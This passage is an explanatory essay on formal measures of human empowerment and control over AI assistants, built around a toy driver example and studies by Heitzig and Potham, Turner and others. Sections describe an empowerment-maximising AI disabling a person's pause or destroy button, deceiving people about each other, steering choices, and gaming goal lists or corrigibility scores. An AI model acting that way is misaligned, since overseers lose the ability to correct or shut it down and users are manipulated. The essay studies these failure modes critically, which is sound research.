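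The argument for amounts is that they measure what a person can bring about. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues leave their version of capacity undivided so that they can compare it with the number of bits a person needs to pursue any of their goals. That number stays the same however many other things an assistant decides. A share can rise without the person being able to do anything new. If the assistant jammed its nine settings in one position, the resident's share would rise from 10% to 100%. A share can also fall just because an evaluator records more detail, as it did when the description of a car trip began to include the route.

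The argument for shares starts from Salge and Polani's observation that control of a shared variable is a limited resource. In one of their simulations, a robot shuts down if a person comes too close. In a ring around the person, the person has high influence on the robot's position and the robot has low influence, because any influence one gains, the other loses. When the total is fixed, amount and share rise and fall together, but they diverge when the total grows. If the first house began with the resident's one setting and the assistant then took charge of nine new ones, the resident's share would fall but their amount would stay at 1 bit, even if one of the new settings was the lock on their front door.

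*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) defines human responsibility as a share of this kind. The share is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the automation's variables are known, divided by the total uncertainty, so the automation is credited first. If the automation's variable is the half-obedient driver's discretion, the passenger's share is 1/2 = 50%. Crediting the person first gives 0.45/2 = 23%. If the variable is where the driver drove, the passenger's share is zero, even with the obedient driver. A published percentage therefore means little without the amounts behind it, the order of crediting and the variable used for the assistant.

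## What is lost when the assistant can withdraw options or steer choices?

Most of the calculations so far describe how the driver behaves now and take the passenger's requests as given. By those calculations, the obedient driver looks like an ideal assistant, because the passenger has 2 bits of influence and the driver's own discretion adds nothing to the outcome. The figures would be the same if the driver were going to stop obeying tomorrow, or if it had talked the passenger into every request.

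### Counting what a person can guarantee

In game theory, a "game form" specifies the players, the actions available to each and the outcome of each combination of actions, but not the players' preferences. *A Modal Logic for Coalitional Power in Games* (2002) calls a group effective for a set of outcomes if the group can guarantee that the outcome is in that set. An effectivity function lists all the sets for which each person or group is effective. *An Axiomatic Approach to Predictability of Outcomes in an Interactive Setting* (Bervoets, 2009) notes that economists often use these functions to model rights as powers to restrict what can happen.

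The guaranteed count G applies this idea to single outcomes:

G = number of outcomes s for which the person has a way of acting that leads to s whatever the assistant does

| Situation | Capacity (bits) | Guaranteed count |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, on foot | 1 | 2 |
| Obedient driver, walking still possible | 2 | 2 |
| Carrier, walking still possible | 1.09 | 2 |
| Obedient driver, walking no longer possible | 2 | 0 |
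| Driver that is unable to disobey | 2 | 4 |

The second and fourth rows have the same capacity, but only the person in the second row has a fallback. The last row differs from both because something outside the driver's control, such as a lock on its software, prevents the driver from refusing. An evaluator therefore has to decide what the assistant could do, as well as observe what it does. For example, if the driver could also lock the front door, the count in the second row would drop to zero.

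Bervoets proposes a related criterion, which counts the possible outcomes of each action and scores a person by the smallest count. The walker can narrow the outcome down to one place, while the passenger who depends on the car could end up in any of four places, whatever they request. But a prisoner with only one possible outcome scores as well as the walker, because the criterion measures predictability. Bervoets thinks predictability is only one part of freedom in social situations.

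People can also be able to prevent an outcome without being able to bring one about. *A new approach to procedural freedom in game forms* ranks procedures by both the outcomes a person can actively determine and those they can actively exclude. A passenger who can no longer walk, but can refuse to get into the car, cannot guarantee reaching any of the four places. They can still make sure they don't end up at the station.

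The guaranteed count is so strict that it gives the obedient driver and the carrier the same score, although most people would much rather depend on the driver. It also needs some tolerance for chance, because an occasional road closure would otherwise reduce every count to zero.

### Allowing for a small chance of failure

A softer test gives some weight to the possibility that the assistant fails. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) design an objective for AI systems based on how reliably people could attain a wide range of possible goals. In an appendix, they suggest that the AI should plan as if it might stop working at any step and do nothing from then on, which should discourage it from making people too dependent on it. The assumed failure rate has to be higher than the rate at which the AI discounts the future, presumably because failures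 would otherwise come too late to affect its plans.

The same idea works for evaluating an assistant. Suppose the obedient driver has a 1% chance of breaking down for good on each trip, and the passenger knows when it has. By the 69th trip, the chance that it still works is 0.99⁶⁹, or about one half. A person who can still walk then has an average capacity of 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 bits. A person who can no longer walk has 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 1 bit, the same as someone who never had the car. After that, they are worse off than someone who never had it.

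The break-even point depends heavily on the assumed breakdown rate. If the chance of a breakdown is 0.1%, it comes after 693 trips instead of 69. Engineers can estimate how often a car breaks down, but there is no comparable record of how often an advanced AI system turns against its users, so an evaluator would have to report results for several rates.

Heitzig and Potham also suggest a harsher version, in which the AI may become permanently corrupted. The calculation then reverses the sign of its measure of human power, so the AI is assumed to work towards reducing that power. Unlike a broken-down car, a hostile driver might block the footpath, so the fallback has value in this version only if the assistant cannot interfere with it.

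Binding commitments address the problem by removing some of the assistant's discretion. Heitzig and Potham show that an AI pursuing their objective would generally commit itself in advance if it could, because people can plan better when they know how it will respond. In their model, the AI can take only actions it hasn't ruled out. If a driver bound itself to obey, its passenger's situation would change from the one in the fourth row of the table to the one in the last.

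### Does a right to opt out settle the matter?

If people can always decline an assistant's help and go on as before, the assistant seems able only to add to their options. The guaranteed count supports this up to a point, since a person who can still walk can always reach at least two places. Pettit would object to the person's dependence on the driver's favour to reach the clinic and the station, but the person could not reach those places before either.

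The argument assumes that the old option stays as good as it was. Bervoets (2006), in *Freedom of Choice in a Social Context*, gives the example of someone who walks in a forest every weekend. A new law then allows the neighbours to hunt there. The walk is still legal, but the walker may give it up for fear of being shot. Similarly, if most people in a town start travelling by car, the shop might move to a site that nobody can reach on foot. A person who had always refused the car would lose an option because of what other people chose.

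The person's own abilities may also decline. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors who examined patients' bowels with a camera. In late 2021, their four clinics in Poland introduced software that highlights possible growths, which the doctors then used only on some days. The study compared 795 examinations from the three months before the software arrived with 648 from the three months after, all done without its help. The doctors found at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancerous) or cancer in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones, a decline of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

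This was a before-and-after comparison, and the patients in the two periods differed. The decline remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the differences they had measured, but Zhou points out that they did not report how long the doctors spent looking, which can greatly affect how much doctors find. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of this kind of skill loss only in the Polish study.

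In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) report a comparison they planned in advance. Thirteen doctors in Norway carried out 5,013 examinations in three phases: before they had the software, while they used it and after it was removed. The table gives the proportion of examinations in which the doctors found a polyp at least 5 mm across.

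| Doctors | Before | With the software | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The software helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Neither group did significantly better or worse after losing it than before getting it, although the study could have missed a modest change. Some of the less experienced doctors carried out fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase.

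Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the skill loss in Poland may have been temporary, because those doctors were still using the software for other patients. If so, the Norwegian result is relevant to a planned withdrawal that gives people time to readjust, while the Polish result is closer to a sudden outage, when people have to rely on the skill they have that day. For the person with the car, the guaranteed count should therefore depend on how far they can walk now, after months of being driven.

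An assistant might also take away a person's ability to opt out. In a simplified model by Heitzig and Potham, a person has a button that pauses the AI and another that destroys it, and the AI can disable either. In one set of calculations, the person has 100 bits of power with the AI's help and 90 without it. An AI that aims to preserve this power leaves the pause button working only if it expects the person to press it less than about one time in eleven. It disables the destroy button unless the chance that the person will use it is negligible. The more power the AI's help adds, the smaller the expected chance of a pause that is enough for it to disable the pause button too, so people could lose the ability to opt out when they depend on the AI most.

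### When recommendations determine the requests

A person can keep every option and every fallback and still leave the choice to the assistant. Suppose the obedient driver recommends one of the four places at random before each trip, and the passenger always asks for that place. The requests are still spread evenly across the four places and still determine the destination, so capacity and effective empowerment both remain at 2 bits. But anyone who knows the recommendation R learns nothing more about the destination from the request, so I(A;S|R) = 0.

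Another passenger follows the recommendation half the time and otherwise picks a place at random. This case reverses the roles in the half-obedient driver example and gives the same numbers.

| Passenger | I(A;S), requests and destinations | I(R;A), recommendations and requests | I(A;S\|R), what requests add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores recommendations | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Follows them half the time | 2 | 0.45 | 1.55 |
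| Always follows them | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The zero in the last row describes only what the passenger actually does. They could still make any other request, and the driver would obey it.

Habits complicate the comparison over many trips. A driver that recommends wherever the passenger went yesterday will seem influential if the passenger goes to the same place every day for a month. Transfer entropy accounts for this by measuring how much past recommendations help to predict the next request, beyond what earlier requests already reveal. Directed information from recommendations to requests adds up these contributions over the whole record. Five trips give 5 × 2 = 10 bits for the passenger who always follows random recommendations. If the passenger has a fixed habit, only the first trip can contribute, because that request predicts all the others.

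Both measures miss steering that never varies. If a driver recommends the station every morning and the passenger always agrees, the driver scores zero because there is no variation to measure. To detect the driver's influence, we have to ask what the passenger would have requested if the driver had recommended something else.

*Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), by Jaques and colleagues, uses this kind of question to train AI agents that play games together. Each agent learns a model of how the others behave. It uses the model to simulate actions that it could have taken instead, and receives a reward for the difference its actual action made to what the others did. For a recommendation r, the calculation is

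influence = Σ p(a|r) log₂ [p(a|r) / p(a)]

Here p(a|r) is the probability of request a after recommendation r, and p(a) is its average probability over the recommendations that the driver could have made. For the passenger who follows half the time, the influence is 0.45 bits, as in the table. For the one who would follow any recommendation but only hears "the station", the influence is 2 bits if the average weights all four possible recommendations equally, and zero again if it weights them by how often the driver makes them.

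Jaques and colleagues call social influence a new form of empowerment. Their agents, which were rewarded for influencing other agents' choices, achieved higher collective rewards than strong comparison agents, many of which failed to learn at all. Such influence can therefore help everyone coordinate, but rewarding an assistant for it would encourage the assistant to steer the person it works for.

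Abel and colleagues call this influence, viewed from the person's side, plasticity. The middle column of the last table therefore measures both how much the passenger responds to the driver's recommendations and how much the driver influences the requests.

The trade-off that they prove is an upper limit on the sum of an agent's empowerment and its plasticity:

empowerment + plasticity ≤ m

The limit m is the most information that the agent's actions or its observations could carry, whichever is smaller. A passenger with four possible requests can convey at most 2 bits per trip. If the passenger observes each recommendation before making a request, their plasticity is I(R;A) and their empowerment is I(A;S|R). The last two columns therefore add up to 2 in every row, and each bit of the request that comes from the driver reduces the passenger's contribution by one bit.

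The limit applies only when both quantities cover the same actions and observations over the same period. An agent can alternate between learning and control. A passenger might spend Sunday evening asking the driver about opening hours, then decide alone where to go for the rest of the week. High plasticity during one conversation is therefore weak evidence that someone has lost influence over their life.

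### What would tell advice from steering?

Good advice also changes what people choose. Suppose a passenger has just moved to a town where four identical buildings house the shop, the park office, the clinic and the station. The passenger says they need a doctor, the driver recommends the right building, and the passenger asks to go there. If this happens with every kind of need, every request matches the recommendation. The figures are then the same as for the passenger who follows random recommendations, with 2 bits from recommendations to requests and 0 bits left over.

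The two cases can be distinguished by I(W;S), which measures how much the destination depends on W, what the person wants before the driver says anything. Without advice, the newcomer can only guess, so I(W;S) is zero, and good advice raises it to 2 bits. For a passenger who knows the town, it starts at 2 bits and falls to zero if they follow random recommendations instead of their own wishes.

Alex Turner, who also worked on attainable utility preservation, makes a similar distinction in the blog post *Formalizing Policy-Modification Corrigibility* (2021). In Turner's example, a person hears arguments about which shoes to buy. If they buy red shoes when they like red and blue shoes when they like blue, their choice depends on their preferences as well as the arguments. If they buy red shoes regardless of their goals, Turner calls it manipulation.

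If this test measures people's wants after the assistant has acted, it is too lenient on an assistant that changes those wants. It would find no loss for a passenger who has come to love the station. But if the test measures wants beforehand, it counts every later change of mind as a loss, including one that the person reached after careful thought and would not want to undo.

Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that an AI pursuing their objective might also deceive people about each other's behaviour, if true beliefs would make it harder for everyone to attain their goals. For example, a driver could tell each passenger that all the others had agreed to share cars. If everyone then shared and the roads cleared, more people would arrive on time, but they would have acted on a lie. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalising the AI for any gap between what people believe about each other and what the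 AI predicts.

An assistant can steer people even with true statements if it selects them carefully, so Turner counts persuasion as non-manipulative only if it presents facts without filtering them. No assistant can mention everything, though, so someone has to judge which omissions matter. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) describes an AI under human control as one that follows a person's instructions "without inappropriately influencing them", and someone likewise has to judge which influence is inappropriate.

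An evaluator could also check whether people reject bad recommendations. If the newcomer asks for a doctor and the driver occasionally suggests the station, a newcomer who objects is still using their own judgement, even if they accept every good suggestion, while one who goes to the station without objecting has stopped choosing. The check works best when the person can recognise a bad recommendation. A newcomer faced with four identical buildings can't, and has to trust the driver's advice.

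### Can people change the assistant's own policy?

Both losses would matter less if the passenger could alter the rule by which the driver responds and makes recommendations. Turner's post proposes a way to measure this ability, inspired by empowerment:

max over p(π_H) of I(π_H ; later policy of the AI)

Here π_H is the policy the person follows now, and the maximum is over all ways of choosing among the policies the person could think of. The calculation holds the current situation and the AI's current policy fixed. Suppose a control panel lets the passenger make the driver obedient, half-obedient, random or inactive. The passenger then has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of influence over the driver's policy. Without the panel, they have no such influence, even if the driver obeys every request. For the same reason, Turner notes that an AI whose fixed policy is to mirror a person's movements would not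 score highly.

Like capacity, the measure counts trivial differences. An AI could raise its score by letting people decide how it would behave in thousands of situations that will never occur. One reader of the post imagined a choice between 10³⁰ good policies and 10⁵⁰ bad ones. Complete control over which bad policy to install would score 166 bits, compared with only 100 for complete control over the good ones. The reader suggested giving more weight to changes that people might want.

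The measure also ignores any harm that comes with a change in the AI's policy. Turner points out that an AI could score highly by killing a person just before it adopts the policy they had asked for. tailcalled, in *tailcalled comments on Formalizing Policy-Modification Corrigibility*, raised the related case of a person locked in a box with a computer that can reprogram the AI. An AI could also score highly by reliably adopting the opposite of the policy people ask for.

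The measure can miss steering for the same reason that capacity does. Persuasion doesn't lower the score as long as the person could think of a way to ignore it. A passenger who always accepts the driver's advice about its settings would keep the full 2 bits and never change anything. The reader who compared good and bad policies also proposed replacing the list of policies a person could think of with the expected effort of finding and adopting each one. A policy would then count for less if the AI made it harder to find.

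Turner presents the measure as interesting, not as a solution, and warns that it is "definitely not safe for a smart AI to optimize against". Later work has tried to build AI systems that accept changes, rather than measure how many changes a system would accept. *Corrigibility Transformation* takes nearly any goal and has the AI choose actions by the reward it would predict if it could block updates without penalty. The AI then gains nothing by actually blocking them. The method produced the intended behaviour in simple grid worlds and in language models given it in their prompts.

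Changes in that scheme arrive through designated channels, so it matters who controls those channels. If only the manufacturer can change the driver's settings, a passenger who can no longer walk still has a guaranteed count of zero, even if the driver accepts every correction it receives.

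## Do measures of goal attainment separate the two better?

Channel capacity doesn't take goals into account, so it counts a choice of radio station the same as a choice of destination, and it gives a full score to a driver who reliably goes to the wrong place. Heitzig and Potham measure how reliably a person would attain each of the things they might want. Their measure can correct both errors, but it still combines options and influence, though in a different way from channel capacity.

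### From goals to individual power

In their definition, a goal is a set of states in which the person would have what they want, such as all the states in which they are at the clinic. The capability C(s, g) measures how well the person would attain goal g from state s if they pursued it. It equals:

- 1 if s already belongs to the goal
- 0 if s does not belong to the goal and nothing further can happen
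- γ times the average capability in the next state, in all other cases

Calculating the average requires the AI's policy and a model of how the person would pursue g, but not knowledge of the person's actual goal. The factor γ is below 1, so a goal that takes longer to attain counts for less. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also allow γ = 1, which makes capability the probability of attaining the goal. A passenger who wants to go to the clinic and asks the half-obedient driver to go there has a capability of 0.625.

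Individual power adds up the capabilities for all possible goals:

I = log₂ Σ C(s, g)^ζ

If a person can attain k goals with certainty and has no chance of attaining the others, their individual power is log₂ k bits. The exponent ζ (zeta) matters only when attaining some goals is uncertain.

Heitzig and Potham derive this formula from seven axioms. The first four require that it makes no difference which goal has which capability, that a higher capability always means more power, that a goal with the same capability in two situations doesn't affect how those situations rank, and that adding an impossible goal changes nothing. Together they require a sum in which each capability first passes through the same increasing function. Under the fifth, a preference for reliability, power rises when capability moves from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one, so the function must curve upwards.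 The sixth requires that reducing all capabilities by the same factor never changes a ranking, which leaves only functions of the form C^ζ with ζ above 1. The seventh makes the power from independent situations add up, which requires the logarithm.

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) supports the fifth axiom with an example that compares a choice between two certain outcomes with a choice between two coin tosses. In the car, one coin toss might lead to the shop or the clinic and the other to the park or the station. This passenger and the walker each have a capacity of 1 bit and, at ζ = 1, an individual power of 1 bit. At ζ = 2, individual power stays at 1 bit for the walker but falls to log₂(4 × 0.5²) = 0 for the passenger, who can't count on reaching any particular place.

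But the axiom can favour changes that a person would reject. Suppose someone reaches the shop 60% of the times they want to and the clinic 40% of the times they want to. Changing these figures to 70% and 30% increases their power, because at ζ = 2 the sum of their squares rises from 0.52 to 0.58. Someone who is ill might well object, but the first axiom rules out giving the clinic more weight.

### Breadth against reliability

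The next table applies the formula to the running example with no discounting. The goals are the places the person might want to reach.

| Case | Capability for each place | Power at ζ = 1 (bits) | Power at ζ = 2 (bits) | Capacity (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, on foot | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Obedient driver | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Half-obedient driver | 0.625 for all four | 1.32 | 0.64 | 0.45 |
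| Carrier | 0.25 for all four | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Always the station | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Driver with eight destinations | 0.627 for all eight | 2.33 | 1.65 | 1 |

Replacing the walk with the half-obedient driver raises individual power from 1 to 1.32 bits at ζ = 1, but lowers it to 0.64 bits at ζ = 2. The walk and the driver give equal power at ζ = 1.47. Anyone using the measure to evaluate this driver therefore has to decide first how much reliability matters compared with breadth. For the driver with eight destinations, the break-even point is about ζ = 2.97, so even at ζ = 2 the extra destinations outweigh the loss of reliability.

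If the person can still walk to the near places and calls the half-obedient driver only for the far ones, individual power is 1.70 bits at ζ = 1 and 1.48 bits at ζ = 2. An unreliable car increases individual power at every value of ζ if the person is free to ignore it.

At ζ = 1, the sum is the number of goals multiplied by the average success rate, so individual power ranks the four-place cases the same way success does for someone equally likely to want each place. Higher values of ζ penalise unreliability, but the formula still uses only the success rate for each goal. It doesn't include how often the same outcome would have occurred if the person had pursued something else, which decisiveness measures.

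Heitzig and Potham suggest ζ = 2, partly because it makes the scale symmetrical. The obedient driver's passenger, who determines everything, scores +2 bits, and the carrier's passenger, for whom chance or the driver determines everything, scores −2. A passenger whose driver always goes to the station scores 0. The last two passengers both have no influence over the destination, so the 2-bit difference between their scores must reflect how predictable the outcome is.

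They also prove a link to capacity for one-step situations in which each outcome is a goal and the person always picks the best action. Individual power is then at least as large as the maximum, over all ways of acting, of

H(S) − ζ × H(S|A)

The first term is the variety of outcomes, and the second contains the part of that variety that the person's actions do not determine. At ζ = 1 this maximum is capacity, and at ζ = 2 each undetermined bit counts twice. The exponent therefore sets the weight of the second quantity relative to the first. Reporting the two separately lets readers choose that weight.

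### Allowing for mistakes

Capacity assumes that a person makes the best possible use of their actions. Individual power can allow for mistakes because it includes a model of the person. Heitzig and Potham show how this would change an AI's behaviour.

In one of their examples, the AI decides how many items to put on a menu. Each item fulfils a different goal, and the person picks the right one with probability e^β / (e^β + k − 1), where k is the number of items and β describes how carefully the person chooses. If β is 3, the person is right 87% of the time with 4 items, 53% with 19 and 17% with 100. At ζ = 2, individual power is 1.60 bits for 4 items, peaks at 2.40 bits for 19 and falls to 1.51 bits for 100. An AI that maximised capacity would keep adding items. The limit at ζ = 2 is still generous, since even with 19 items the person picks the wrong one almost half the time. The menu length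 that maximises individual power is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), so the best menu gets shorter as ζ increases and grows without limit as ζ approaches 1.

An AI with this objective would also sometimes ask for confirmation. Suppose a person makes a mistake 10% of the time when giving or confirming an order, and γ is 0.99. If the AI obeys at once, the person's capability is 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.891. If it asks for confirmation once, a wrong result requires two mistakes in a row, because a single mistake only restarts the procedure. Capability then rises to 0.964 despite the delay. If it asks a second time, the added delay outweighs the benefit, and capability falls slightly to 0.958.

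### A remote control without labels

People can also fail because they don't know what their actions do. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, an online post, imagines an AI that hands someone a "remote control to the universe" without telling them what the buttons do, and argues that this person isn't particularly empowered.

In a small version with the car, four unlabelled buttons would each reliably send it to a different place. The buttons determine the destination, so capacity is 2 bits, as with the obedient driver. But a passenger who has to guess reaches the place they want only 25% of the time, so their individual power is 0 bits at ζ = 1 and −2 bits at ζ = 2, as with the carrier. With 1,024 buttons for 1,024 places, capacity would be 10 bits, while individual power would be 0 bits at ζ = 1 and −10 bits at ζ = 2.

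The passenger can learn by trying the buttons. Three trips are enough to identify all four, but identifying 1,024 could take 1,023 trips, or almost three years at one trip a day. Labels remove the delay. In Heitzig and Potham's 2025 version, the AI models the person as cautious and expecting the worst action that the AI hasn't ruled out. The AI can therefore increase the person's power by labelling its buttons and committing to follow the labels. In the 2026 version, if the AI has fewer buttons than ways to help, it groups similar goals and gives each group a button.

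*Active Inference* shows the value of such information in a simulated T-shaped maze. Cheese lies at one end of the crossbar and an electric shock at the other, and a cue shows which is where. Before reading the cue, the agent expects an even chance of cheese or shock whether it goes left or right, so the two moves count as one action. Going to the cue is a second distinguishable action, which gives the agent 1 bit of empowerment. After reading the cue, the agent expects a different result from each of the three actions, so its empowerment rises to log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits, although the maze is the same.

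A false belief could raise this figure too, because it depends on the result the agent expects. Individual power avoids that problem by using the person's beliefs only to predict what they would do, and how the world actually works to calculate what would follow. If the carrier's passenger believes that the car obeys, their capability for each place is still 0.25. If the obedient driver's passenger wrongly believes that asking is useless and so never asks, their capability is low even though the driver would comply. *Active Inference* has no working definition of "true" empowerment (what an agent can actually do), and capability is a reasonable candidate.

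A reader of the post about the remote control similarly compares a piano with a programming language for sound waves. The language can produce any sound, but the reader finds the piano more empowering. A count of possible sounds would favour the language, while a measure of goal attainment could favour the piano for anyone who plays it better than they program.

### When every goal is met anyway

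Suppose the assistant runs errands instead of driving the person around. The person might want groceries from the shop, the dog walked in the park, a prescription from the clinic or a ticket from the station. The assistant does all four errands every day, whatever the person says or does.

Each goal is certain to come about, so each capability is 1. Individual power is log₂ 4 = 2 bits at every value of ζ, as high as with the obedient driver. But the person's actions change nothing, so capacity is 0. With N such goals, individual power is log₂ N and influence is still zero.

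Heitzig and Potham's definitions allow this case. Their only condition on the set of goals is that every state belongs to at least one, so a single state can belong to several. Capability depends on how likely a goal is to come about while the person pursues it, whether or not the pursuit contributed. They describe power as the capability to "bring about" whatever conditions a person might desire, but the formula also counts conditions that would have come about without the person's efforts.

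Their 2025 paper lists a requirement that would exclude the case, namely that each possible course of events fulfil exactly one goal. The goals would then have to be complete combinations, such as "groceries and a prescription, but no ticket and no dog walk". Four errands allow 16 combinations, so an assistant that carried out any combination on request would give the person log₂ 16 = 4 bits, and one that always did everything would give 0. But people seldom want such exact combinations. Someone who wants groceries usually doesn't mind whether the dog has also had a walk.

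Ruiz-Serra and colleagues handle overlapping goals differently, by counting only the first candidate goal to be met. If the assistant always buys the groceries first, groceries have a capability of 1 and the other goals have 0, so individual power is again 0. They present this rule as a device for analysis and don't claim that people care about the order. Their lower bound for overlapping goals, which uses interaction logs, is also 0 when every goal is met regardless.

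Another remedy follows from Brian Barry's distinction between luck and decisiveness. An evaluator could subtract from each capability the probability that the goal would come about even if the person pursued something else. With the assistant that does everything, all four differences are 1 − 1 = 0, and with one that runs only the errand the person asks for, they are 1 − 0 = 1.

A defender of the original formula can reply that this person lacks nothing. They have their groceries, prescription and ticket, and their dog gets plenty of exercise, so it seems perverse to mark the assistant down because they didn't have to ask. G. A. Cohen's remark that people are often well off because somebody looks after them supports this reply.

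This reply depends on which goals are listed. If the person decides to keep the dog at home because it is injured, the assistant will walk it anyway, but this doesn't affect the score because "dog stays at home" is not a listed goal. If the list also includes leaving each errand undone, it has eight goals, and no assistant can satisfy them all at once. The assistant that does everything satisfies four, for log₂ 4 = 2 bits, while one that follows instructions can satisfy whichever of the eight the person chooses, for log₂ 8 = 3 bits. The longer list separates the two assistants, but the person without influence still gets two thirds of the maximum.

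Such a person also has no influence over whether the help continues. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, rough notes on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, praises that paper's argument that culture has so far had to keep people economically productive, and therefore alive. That constraint would no longer apply once AI made human labour obsolete. If people's needs are met partly because others depend on their work, a measure of how well those needs are met today could stay high while that dependence disappeared.

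### How much do outcomes reveal about goals?

Goal revelation, or how much an observer could learn about a person's goal by watching what happens, lies between attainment and capacity. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that four quantities always come in the same order:

floor from attainment ≤ goal revelation ≤ realised influence ≤ capacity

Realised influence is the directed information from the person's actions to the course of events, given how they actually act. Capacity is the maximum of this quantity over all ways of acting, including the person's own, so realised influence can't exceed it.

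Goal revelation can't exceed realised influence, because a goal affects the world only through what the person does. The two are equal if the goal fully determines how the person acts in each situation. If the person also acts at random, some of the variation they cause is unrelated to their goal.

The floor comes from a guessing game. If people usually attain their goals, and no two goals can be met at once, an observer can guess the goal from the outcome and will usually be right. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, turns the success rate into a minimum amount of information. For N equally likely goals, the floor is

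B = log₂ N − h(e) − e × log₂(N − 1)

where e = 1 − 2^I / N, and h(e) is the entropy of an event with probability e. If e is above (N − 1)/N, which is the error rate of a random guess, the floor is zero. At ζ = 1, e is simply the average failure rate.

The next table gives all four quantities for the running example at ζ = 1. The walker goes to the shop or the park when they want to go there, and picks one of the two at random when they want a place too far away. The last driver follows a circular route and always goes one stop past the requested place.

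| Case | Floor (bits) | Goal revelation (bits) | Realised influence (bits) | Capacity (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, on foot | 0.21 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Obedient driver | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Half-obedient driver | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Carrier | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always one stop too far | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The walker fully controls where they go, but half their trips are random substitutes for a place they can't reach, so their destination is weak evidence of what they wanted. The floor is higher for the half-obedient driver than for the walker, as is success. At ζ = 2, the driver's floor falls to 0.07 bits while the walker's stays at 0.21, which reverses the ranking.

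In the last row, the passenger asks for what they want and never gets it, but an observer who knows the pattern can work out the request from the destination. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that this can happen whenever an interface scrambles which outcome goes with which goal. In their smallest example, a person has two possible goals and attains the one they pursue 90% of the time. The other 10% of attempts end in a failure that looks the same for both goals, and goal revelation is 0.9 bits. If the interface swaps the two outcomes and the person keeps acting as before, goal revelation is still 0.9 bits, but the person never succeeds and the floor falls from 0.53 bits to zero.

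An assistant that maximised goal revelation would therefore have no reason to prefer the working interface to the swapped one. The proof assumes that people's behaviour doesn't change, so it applies most directly when they have no time to notice the swap and adapt.

Goal revelation is more useful for explaining why outcomes don't reveal a person's goals. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues divide the missing information into aliasing, where different goals lead to the same behaviour, and ambiguity, where different behaviours lead to outcomes an observer can't tell apart. Someone with a hundred goals but only two ways of behaving can reveal at most 1 bit, however reliable the assistant is.

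In the car example, a destination can reveal at most 2 bits. The half-obedient driver loses 1.55 of them to ambiguity, because the passenger makes different requests but the driver often ignores them. A passenger who accepts the obedient driver's suggestion of the station every morning, whatever they had wanted, loses all 2 bits to aliasing. The first case is overriding and the second is steering, which capacity cannot detect. But aliasing can also occur without steering. The walker who wants the clinic behaves like the walker who wants the station because neither place is within reach.

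To compare the measures in less contrived situations, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues simulated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. Each state had eight actions, which led to five possible outcomes with random probabilities. Any outcome could be the simulated person's goal, and the person always chose the action most likely to achieve it. Average capacity was 0.585 bits, of which 0.497 was goal revelation, and the guaranteed floor was 0.274 bits.

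| Measures compared | Rank correlation | Same best state |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity and goal revelation | 0.75 | 57.8% |
| Goal revelation and floor | 0.62 | 41.8% |
| Capacity and floor | 0.58 | not given |

The rank correlation is Kendall's tau. A value of 0.58 means that two measures rank about 79% of pairs of states the same way, and 0.75 means about 88%. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare the 57.8% to a coin flip, but two random choices among 50 states would match only 2% of the time. The misses were also close, since the state with the highest floor was, on average, at the 96th percentile for goal revelation.

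The measures probably agree more in the simulation than they would in practice. The simulation contained no trivial outcomes or scrambled interfaces, the two things that can make the measures disagree most. It also had no overlapping goals, so it didn't test whether individual power counts outcomes that would have happened anyway. Agreement fell as the situations became more complex. The rank correlation between capacity and goal revelation fell from 0.86 with three goals and four actions to 0.70 with eight goals and twelve actions.

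### Choosing the goals and modelling the person

All the attainment figures depend on the list of possible goals. Suppose one driver reliably serves the shop, the park and the clinic, while another serves only the station but lets the passenger choose among eight platforms. If each platform counts as a separate goal, the second driver gives the passenger log₂ 8 = 3 bits and the first gives log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. If the station counts as one goal, the second driver's figure is zero. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that some goals have many more variations than others, which can distort the measure.

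One of their suggestions is to make every state a goal, so nobody has to draw up a list. But this brings back the problem with the board of seven switches, whose positions far outnumber the rooms. Heitzig and Potham (2025) themselves thought that single states were too specific to serve as goals, and that the results would not be very robust to describing the world in finer detail.

A fixed list of goals can also miss some of an assistant's effects. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that AI can widen the range of goals people set, for instance by suggesting options they would not have noticed, and can also disrupt their ability to set goals. If the driver mentions a museum the passenger had never heard of, an evaluation based on the original four places would record no gain. Adding the museum to the list afterwards would capture the gain, but an assistant that could add goals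 itself could raise its score by choosing ones that are easy to attain. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that an AI maximising individual power could game the choice of goals in this way.

Heitzig and Potham also mention an intermediate option, in which the AI gradually learns which goals are likely and gives them more weight. This would reduce the influence of trivial goals, but it would require the AI to infer what people want, which the approach was designed to avoid. It would also give less weight to goals that a person has not yet had reason to pursue.

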